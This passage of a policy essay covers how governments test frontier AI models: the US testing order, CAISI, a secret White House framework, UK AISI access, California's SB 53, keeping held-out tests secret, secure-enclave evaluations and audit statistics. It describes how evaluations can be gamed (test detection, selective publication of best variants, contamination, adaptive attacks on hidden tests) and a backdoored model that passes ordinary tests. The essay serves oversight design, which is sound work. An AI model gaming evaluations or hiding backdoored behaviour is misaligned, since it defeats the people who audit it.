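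The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a new model to a group of banks on March 1, the government could start testing on January 30. If it found on February 20 that the model could shut down a power station, it could ask the developer to wait, but the order gives it no power to require a delay. The order also expressly states that the section does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval before release.

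The window of up to 30 days is still useful. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a month would be long by recent standards, and a developer that learns of a serious flaw usually has its own reasons to fix it. But the window could last only two days, and the process starts only when a developer comes forward. The order also ties coverage to hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens might never qualify.

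Some people thought the order did too little. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, told Roll Call (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026) that Congress should make government review compulsory, as several bills would.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI already had its own voluntary arrangement. Its predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month CNN found that the announcement was no longer on the department's website.

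The executive order gave the leading role to the NSA and other security agencies, which only had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Officials then told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews while the government carried out the order, according to the Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, in a story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026). The centre then had no permanent leader and had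 stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026).

None of this shows that the centre's testing got worse. But under a voluntary agreement, the public sees test results only if somebody publishes them, and the government can stop publishing as easily as a company can stop cooperating.

### A framework the public cannot read

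A White House official confirmed on August 3, 2026 that the voluntary framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with a few companies and told them the White House would not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret more than a month later.

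Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. That is an odd omission for a policy about hacking, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it.

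A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for companies to tell the public about incidents involving unreleased models, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Even the participating companies were largely working from memory.

Companies that the White House had not briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Nolan's Fortune article *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that critics feared the government was quietly deciding which companies would get a head start. Representative Lori Trahan told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

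Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued several agencies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government responded within weeks with 132 pages. Gary Marcus found nearly everything of interest blacked out, apart from the names of two officials involved (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

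The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, partly because hackers might learn from the tasks. The case for secrecy seems much weaker for the definition of a covered model and for what the government does after a bad result. NIST's face recognition programme keeps its photographs private but publishes its rules and results.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to find errors. If the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model would escape review and the public would have no way to know.

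The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Security agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and nobody can currently check who deserves it.

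This would be a real improvement at modest cost, but the assessors would still depend on the government, since the Defense Department sponsors much of their work. They could catch a badly designed benchmark but might be slow to complain if the government ignored the results.

### Britain loses early access and gets it back

British ministers have promised AI legislation several times. In November 2024 the government said it would put its testing body on a statutory footing, but the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told a parliamentary committee that developers might still submit models voluntarily (Hersey, 2024, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*). In July 2025 another minister, Feryal Clark, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government would bring forward AI legislation. By August 2026 there was still no law, and Narayan told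 the Reuters journalist Sandle that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models before US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more practical explanation, that the White House wanted to be sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

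The US government has a serious reason to limit access, even for people who work for an ally. If a new model can find flaws in software that American hospitals use, the government will want time to fix them before more people have the model.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* that the companies did not object and that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

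The White House reversed its position about two weeks after the request became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) summarises an October 11 Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with AISI before release.

In November a House of Commons committee concluded that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would get access to new models before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop their deployment.

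Pressure also came from inside the government. On December 5 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before release, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She contrasted AISI's funding of £80 million a year with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, or £25,000 for every pound AISI receives. Reynolds rejected compulsory testing the next day. According to Business Quarter, the government wants to agree common safeguards with other countries during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

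The September episode weakens Reynolds's argument. Constantin notes that officials fear a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, but AISI lost some of that access when Britain had no regulator and no law. A request from another government was enough, and companies could comply without legal penalty.

A British law might not have helped much, though. An American company facing a legal duty in London and a conflicting request from the White House could not have satisfied both, and its headquarters, staff and data centres are mostly in the United States. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Such a law would give companies a reason to argue Britain's case in Washington, but it would give Britain less leverage over a model that a company was using internally and did not yet want to sell there.

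I would expect the speed of the reversal to comfort the government more than it should.

### Disclosure instead of access

A government can also make developers publish information without giving anyone a right to test the model. California did this in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required independent audits.

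SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

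Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

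This meets most of the objections to access. No outsider handles the weights, the state doesn't have to choose a test, and a company can comply without delaying a release. It also gives the public more than the federal framework does, because anyone can read a company's promises and complain if it breaks them.

But California would struggle to check the claims. Suppose the developer reported that its model gave forbidden answers 2% of the time, including instructions for a biological weapon, and the true rate was 4%. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. To bring a case, the state would have to suspect that the figure was wrong, and SB 53 gives it no right to rerun the test. Officials could query the model as ordinary customers if it was on sale, but they would depend on the developer's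 summaries if it was used only internally.

The state might also hear from an employee who already has the access it lacks. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

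## Whether held-out test sets stay secret and valid

A regulator needs a held-out test set whether it tests a model itself or relies on an independent evaluator, and keeping the set secret is hard. Each score the developer receives reveals a little about the test, and an evaluator usually has to send the developer the questions.

### Two kinds of held-out data

People use "held-out test set" for two proposals. Under one, the developer splits its own data at random, gives the regulator one part and promises not to train on that part. Under the other, the regulator writes or collects data that the developer has never had.

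Suppose the developer has 5,000 prompts of its own, tunes its model on 4,000 and gives the regulator the other 1,000. If the model gives forbidden answers to 2% of the 4,000 and 5% of the 1,000, the developer has probably overfitted, fitting the model to particular prompts rather than fixing the underlying problem. Both groups came from the same pool, so neither should be harder, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But if the developer's staff wrote all 5,000 prompts in English, the regulator cannot use those 1,000 to learn how the model behaves in Swahili. The regulator also has to trust that the developer did not keep a copy of the prompts it handed over.

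A regulator's own prompts can expose both overfitting and failures the developer never looked for, but a bad score on them is hard to interpret. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019) divides the difference between an old test score and a new one into three parts. The adaptivity gap comes from developers fitting their models to the old test. The distribution gap comes from new questions that differ in kind, for example by being harder, and the rest of the difference is chance. For a single model, it is unclear how to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap.

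A regulator with both kinds of data could better distinguish overfitting from a difference in the prompts. If the model scored worse on the developer's slice than on the 4,000 prompts the developer kept, that would suggest overfitting. A drop in score from the slice to the regulator's prompts would suggest that the prompts differ.

### Rare failures need very large tests

If people send a model a million risky prompts a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 forbidden answers a day. A regulator might reasonably want proof that the rate is lower.

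Suppose the model answers *n* independent prompts without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 1,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

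Even good models will often fail such a test. A model with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has about a 78% chance of giving at least one forbidden answer in 30,000 prompts.

At $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost only about $750. Writing the prompts is harder, because the rule requires 30,000 independent requests, not rewordings of a smaller number. If an automated grader wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, people will also have to check about 1,500 false alarms. If the grader misses half of the forbidden answers, as GPT-5 did in the study by Hu, Wei and Atluri, the regulator needs about 60,000 clean answers instead of 30,000.

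The bound also covers only prompts like those in the test. Someone who disguises one request about explosives in hundreds of ways is not choosing prompts at random, so a very low failure rate on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how soon that person will succeed.

### How a test wears out

A developer that tests several models on the same hidden questions will get a flattering score for one of them by luck. This is easy to correct for if the developer chose all the models in advance. With *k* models and *n* questions, the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most

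2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model and rises only to 6.4 points for 100 models. The formula must hold for any failure rate, so its one-model margin is wider than the 0.9 points for a rate near 2%.

The formula stops working when the developer uses each score to design the next model. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows why. For example, a developer could submit 200 sets of random answers to a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get a score for each. About half of the sets would score above 50% by luck. If the developer kept only those sets and took their majority answer to each question, the combined answers would score about 60%, although the developer knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions.

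A developer can do something similar without meaning to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated data in which 10,000 variables had no connection with the label to be predicted. They picked the 500 variables that seemed most useful in the training data, after checking that each one's correlation with the label pointed the same way in the holdout data. A classifier built from those variables scored over 63% on the holdout data, although its true accuracy was 50%.

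The regulator can limit how much a developer adapts to the test by returning less information. If it replies only "pass" or "fail", ten replies have at most 1,024 possible sequences, so the developer can adapt in at most 1,024 ways. Suppose the test would give a misleading result one time in a million for a model chosen in advance. Dwork and colleagues' argument implies that for a model chosen after seeing those ten replies, the chance is at most 1,024 times higher, or about one in 1,000.

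### Two ways to reuse a hidden test

Developers would often like more than a pass or a fail, since a score helps them fix their models. Dwork and colleagues designed a "reusable holdout" that gives real scores sparingly. For a safety test, the regulator would need a practice set that the developer can see and a secret set that it cannot. It would also choose a threshold, say one percentage point, and a budget, say ten. The procedure would run as follows:

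1. The developer submits a model, and the regulator measures the rate of forbidden answers on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than the threshold, with a little random noise added, the regulator returns the practice rate. The developer already knew that number, so it learns only that the secret rate is close.
3. If they differ by more, the regulator returns the secret rate with some noise added and deducts one from the budget.
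4. When the budget reaches zero, the regulator stops answering.

Suppose the first version's rate is 2.0% on the practice set and 2.4% on the secret one. These are close, so the developer gets back the practice rate, 2.0%. It then tunes the model until the practice rate is 0.5%, but the secret rate is now 2.6%. Because the gap is wide, the developer gets back about 2.7%, and its budget falls to nine. Only answers of this second kind reduce the budget, so a developer that never overfits can keep asking for a very long time.

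The method looks too coarse for failures as rare as 2%. Dwork and colleagues' experiment used a threshold of four percentage points with 10,000 holdout records, so the reported accuracy could be wrong by up to four points. To guarantee an error below one point with 95% confidence for 100 queries and a budget of ten, their theorem requires about 1.4 billion test items. They did not intend the values in the proof for direct use, and much looser settings did prevent overfitting in the experiment, but a regulator that relied on those settings could not cite the theorem in court.

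Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, needs no practice set. The regulator publishes a new score only when a model beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of half a percentage point, a first model with an error rate of 3.1% gets a score of 3.0%. A second model with an error rate of 2.8% has not improved by enough, so the developer sees 3.0% again. A third with an error rate of 2.1% gets 2.0%.

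Blum and Hardt tried a version of the voting attack on 4,000 hidden labels. Ordinary scoring became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range that chance would produce. They also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, and the results were very close to the original rankings.

The table shows how the worst error depends on the number of scores, *k*, and the number of test questions, *n*. The formulas omit constants, so they show how fast each error grows but not which is larger.

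| How the developer uses its scores | Error grows with | Effect of raising *k* from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses every model before seeing a score | √(ln *k* / *n*) | 1.7 times larger |
| Adapts to exact scores, as in the voting attack | √(*k* / *n*) | 10 times larger |
| Adapts to scores from the Ladder | ∛(ln *k* / *n*) | 1.4 times larger |

The Ladder has a serious drawback for a regulator because it reports only the best score so far. If the developer's fourth model scores 3.4%, the published figure stays at 2.0%. That suits a competition, where the aim is to find the best entry, but a regulator wants to know about the model people are using. The regulator could still send the Ladder's figure to the developer and keep the model's actual score for its own decisions.

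Developers could also weaken the protection by submitting under several names. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. A regulator would have to count a company and its subsidiaries as one developer. It could also limit submissions, as NIST does for face recognition software.

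### How much overfitting researchers have found

Although these attacks are possible, machine learning researchers reused the same tests for years with surprisingly little harm. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test by repeating the original procedure with photographs from the same website and period. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

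Reuse of the old test probably did not cause the drop in scores. The ranking of the models barely changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost more if developers had been fitting their models to the old test. Recht and colleagues could restore the original scores almost exactly by choosing the easiest of the new photographs.

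This is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because even researchers who tried to copy a test exactly changed its difficulty enough to move scores by more than ten points. A regulator's new prompts could therefore easily be harder than the developer's.

Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it splits each test at random. Competitors see their scores on one part during the contest, and the other part decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions. Even among the top entries, any overfitting typically inflated accuracy by less than one point. The exceptions included a public test set with only 90 examples and a contest whose data came from just seven people. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its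 authors as "deeply surprised" by these findings.

Blum and Hardt suggest one explanation, which is that competitors who only check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best are using the scores much as the Ladder would. The question is still open, though. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect of using the test set to tune every model being compared.

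A language model may have been trained on both the questions and the answers in a test. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident when a developer trains on text from the internet. Kaggle's competitions mostly avoided this problem because competitors never saw the answers to the hidden part.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) summarises the recent evidence. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found strong signs that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models they tested. In 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues found that such contamination raised scores, and that the effect grew with its amount and the size of the model. Leaked questions would therefore most distort the scores of the largest models, which are also the ones regulators worry about most.

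Developers can also exploit a test they have never seen. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which found that one frontier lab tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best. If all 27 had been equally good and their errors independent, the best would still have scored about two standard errors above its true level.

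The work of Xu and colleagues shows why evaluators are reluctant to send developers their test questions. But they studied public benchmarks, so their results cannot show how often a developer trains on questions that an evaluator sends it privately.

### Who can see the questions

When an evaluator sends a prompt through a developer's API, the developer's servers receive it in readable form. Some companies offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what certain customers send. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. A secret test may therefore be compromised after one use.

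Some test makers already plan for leaks. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a "semi-private" set for commercial models and a fully private one that its makers do not send to commercial APIs. They tested OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private set. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) also reports scores from a semi-private set, for a later version of the test called ARC-AGI-2.

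A regulator needs fewer secret prompts if it tests several companies with the same prompts at the same time. If it tests five developers four times a year with 1,000 prompts each time, it needs 4,000 new prompts a year rather than 20,000. This works only if the developers don't share the prompts. The regulator should also be careful about which model it uses as a grader, because grading every company's answers with OpenAI's model through OpenAI's API would give OpenAI the whole test.

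Evaluators may want to hide their methods as well as their questions. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars could recognise an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signs. The company might not have managed this if it had known less about the test procedure. An AI developer might not need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout.

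Developers have their own secrets to protect, and they may also want to watch evaluators to make sure they follow the agreed rules and protect what they learn. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem because each side wants to see something the other wants to hide. They object that most proposals for secure testing protect only the developer, and they consider three remedies.

The simplest way to keep a test set secret is to use a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells the regulator and the developer only what each needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

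Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could help keep test sets secret. Existing versions protect the model but assume its owner can see the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would let a company prove it was not logging the prompts sent to its API. The European Commission can require a developer to disable logging, but it would still have to check that the developer had obeyed.

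Their third remedy is special hardware, and government institutes have already tried it.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

Tlaie and Farrell recommend secure enclaves, which encrypt the data they are working on so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of all the software it is running. Outsiders can check that signature before they send the chip any data.

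For a double-blind test, one side rents a machine with an enclave, and both sides check that its fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted prompts. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. The enclave then runs the test, and the result goes to whoever the two sides agreed should receive it.

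Code can contain trade secrets too, so a developer may want to hide parts of it. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn what the hidden code does, but can be fairly confident that it isn't copying the prompts.

The UK's AISI and Anthropic tried the idea in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes the software. In place of their real secrets, they used GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, and five rows from a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the five rows.

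In 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the first trial with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial in August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

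Using an enclave adds little to the computing cost of a test. Trask and colleagues put the increase at less than 5%, which would add less than $40 to a test that otherwise costs $750 in computing. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured a delay of just under 1% for a large model with long inputs. Staff time costs more, and Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the human work of making legal agreements and reviewing code.

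The evaluators still had to trust Google. Removing Google's proprietary code from the system would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect the whole system or confirm that it used only approved functions. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together against them, and here the cloud company also owned the model. A regulator that suspected a developer of cheating should insist that other companies provide the cloud and the verification.

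Enclaves can also have ordinary software bugs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 problems in the enclaves Meta uses to process private messages. Eight were severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees.

Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many. According to the 2024 pilot's report, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes new hardware that would reveal only the final result to each side, but regulators cannot buy it yet.

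In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement between the US government and OpenMined. For now, enclaves seem ready to run fixed lists of prompts on models of modest size. That is enough for tests like the one for the 2% claim, but not for tests of the most capable systems.

### Hidden medical images

In medicine, an outside body keeps a test set for many companies to use. The US Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) collects scans from several institutions and withholds some of them so that developers of diagnostic software cannot train on them. Slides from MIDRC (2023) show an 80/20 split of its curated images and describe the aim as "lowering the barrier to AI validation for FDA submissions".

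MIDRC chooses the hidden images by stratified sampling, which keeps patient demographics similar in the hidden set and the full collection. If 10% of all the images came from women over 70, about 10% of the hidden ones should too. A purely random draw could leave too few hidden images from a small group for testing.

With this design, the developer never held the hidden scans, so the regulator does not have to trust it to keep them out of training, as it would if the developer had set aside its own test data. But the open and hidden scans still come from the same institutions. Software that does well on both could fail at a hospital with older scanners or different patients, and a fixed collection will become less representative as equipment and populations change.

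Even a large collection may be too small to test software on rare diseases. Suppose it holds 100,000 scans, 20,000 of them hidden, and a disease appears in one scan in 1,000. The hidden scans will include about 20 cases. If the software finds all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

An AI regulator could copy the arrangement by having one body write a large pool of prompts, publish some for developers to practise on and keep the rest secret. AILuminate's reserve already works this way on a small scale.

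### Letting developers contest a secret test

A company facing a fine because of its results on a secret test has a fair claim to see the evidence, but a regulator that discloses all of it has to write a new test.

Test sets are often less secret than they seem, because the developer may already have every prompt that the regulator sent through the developer's ordinary API. In that case, the regulator might as well disclose them. Keeping the prompts secret is worthwhile only if the test ran in an enclave, on the regulator's own machines or under some other protection that the regulator trusts.

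If a developer disputes the grading, the regulator could disclose a random sample of the disputed answers. Suppose the developer claims that its model gives forbidden answers to 2% of prompts, but the regulator counts 350 in 10,000, or 3.5%. The regulator picks 100 of the 350 at random and shows them, with their prompts, to the developer and a neutral panel. If the panel upholds 90, the best estimate is that about 315 of the 350 would stand, for a corrected rate of about 3.2%. The sampling adds a margin of error of roughly 0.2 percentage points, so the rate would still be well above the developer's claim. The other 9,900 prompts would stay secret.

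Random choice is essential because, if the regulator picked the 100 worst answers, the developer could reasonably object that the other 250 were weaker. Under the EU's rules, a few of the developer's outside experts might be able to examine those 250 in confidence.

Bucknall and colleagues consider the objection that the public may need to see how evaluators work to judge whether they are any good. They suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators instead, and that regulators could keep tests only as secret as the subject requires, with more secrecy for national security than for less sensitive topics.

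The other objection is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators find problems. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped more if they had known more about the testing method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather tell evaluators more about the model than tell developers more about the test. Evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the company already knows, but they would stay more independent.

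Regulators can also publish old tests. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends that organisers of repeated competitions keep several test sets and, after each round, turn the old one into practice material. A regulator could write 20,000 prompts at once, divide them at random into 20 batches and use four batches a year. After each round it would publish the batch, except for prompts that would themselves help someone build a weapon. Developers could then dispute individual questions, and researchers could check the regulator's grading.

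Random division also keeps the rounds comparable, since no batch should be much harder than another. But the supply would last only five years, and people would invent new ways to get around refusals in the meantime. The regulator would have to add new prompts, which might be harder or easier than the old ones. It could measure the difference by running both sets on an open-weight model released before the regulator published any batch. It could run this model on its own computers, so no developer would see the new prompts.

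## How much can be learned through an API

Even if a regulator keeps its prompts secret, an API shows it only the model's answers, and researchers disagree about whether those are enough. Cen and Alur think every auditor should have at least this black-box access, and that many audits need little else. Casper and colleagues think an audit that relies on black-box access alone cannot be rigorous. A later study, which Cen co-wrote in November 2026, measured the value of deeper access in three kinds of audit.

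### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to overturn a starting assumption. They write the legal requirement as a function *g* of the model *f*, arranged so that the model complies if *g*(*f*) is zero or less. If a law capped forbidden answers at 2%, *g*(*f*) would be the model's true rate minus 2%. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis (H₀), is that the model complies, and the alternative (H₁) is that it doesn't:

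H₀: *g*(*f*) ≤ 0, against H₁: *g*(*f*) > 0

The evidence consists of the prompts and the model's answers, plus anything else the regulator can get. The regulator needs a rule for when that evidence is strong enough to reject H₀, the hypothesis that the model complies. It also needs a tolerance, the highest risk it will accept of wrongly finding that a compliant model doesn't comply. It has to make assumptions about how the evidence arose, such as that its prompts resemble what people really ask. The power of the test is the chance of detecting a model that doesn't comply.

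Suppose the regulator sends 1,000 independent prompts and accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting H₀. It can then reject H₀ if it counts 29 or more forbidden answers. This test detects a model with a true rate of 4% about 97% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 3% only about 60% of the time. With 5,000 prompts, the chance of detecting the 3% model rises above 99%.

The regulator could also start from the opposite assumption, that the model breaks the rule until the developer proves otherwise. With the same 1,000 prompts and tolerance, the model would pass only if it gave 12 or fewer forbidden answers. A model that gave 20 would therefore fail, although it would pass if the regulator presumed compliance. Cen and Alur compare this choice to a legal presumption, because it decides who carries the burden of proof and who benefits when evidence is missing. If the law presumes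 compliance, a developer does best by handing over as little evidence as possible.

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using automated hiring tools without a yearly independent bias audit. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't state the null hypothesis. A statistical test can produce significant evidence against its null hypothesis but not for it. If the null hypothesis is that the tool treats groups equally, and the tool does, no amount of data will satisfy the rule as written. An employer with a biased tool has a reason to release very little data.

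In this framework, extra access is worth having if it raises the power of the test. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access under the New York law, because the law concerns how often a tool selects people from different groups, and a regulator can calculate that from the outputs. Audits of privacy, or of whether a model has "unlearned" someone's data, may require more access.

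Seeing the probabilities behind an answer can also increase a test's statistical power. Suppose a test asks for one-word answers and the model has a 2% chance of giving the forbidden word on every prompt. A regulator that sees only the answers needs thousands of prompts to measure that rate accurately, while one that sees the probabilities can get it from a single prompt. But if the model always gives the forbidden word on 2% of the prompts and never on the rest, the probabilities add nothing. They also help less with long answers, where no single word makes the answer forbidden.

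The regulator could save effort by having the developer run most of the test and then checking its work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) calculates how many samples such a check needs. Halving the gap that the regulator wants to detect takes four times as many samples when the test cases are records of real people, but only twice as many calls to the program when a program generates the cases and the regulator can choose its random numbers. With real records, the regulator runs the model on only a small share of the sample but has to send the whole sample to the developer, so the test set can't stay secret.

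### What queries can miss

Casper and colleagues' basic objection is that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. Backdoors are the clearest example. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular six-digit code. A regulator that tried 10,000 different codes would have a 1% chance of finding it. The model could pass every ordinary test, and the hypothesis test would not help because its assumption about the prompts would be wrong.

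White-box access helps evaluators direct their search for failures. They can use a model's gradients to calculate how small changes to the input would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, and then pursue the most promising changes. Many black-box attacks use large numbers of queries to approximate the same information. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on open models, then trying the attacks on other models. A regulator without internal access can also use attacks found on open models, but they may not work on a model that differs much from those.

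An evaluator using an API may not be able to tell which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if a customer can use the model without the filter. Casper and colleagues add that asking the model for its reasons is unreliable, because a model's explanation of an answer often doesn't match how it reached that answer.

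One ambitious claim for internal access is that it can provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, a chatbot might adapt its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for signs of this. If a classifier that reads the model's internal values could not tell whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, a tester would have much better evidence that the chatbot ignores the user's politics. But a capable model will usually keep track of what the user has just told it, whether or not it uses the information, so the test could clear a model but would probably be inconclusive for most.

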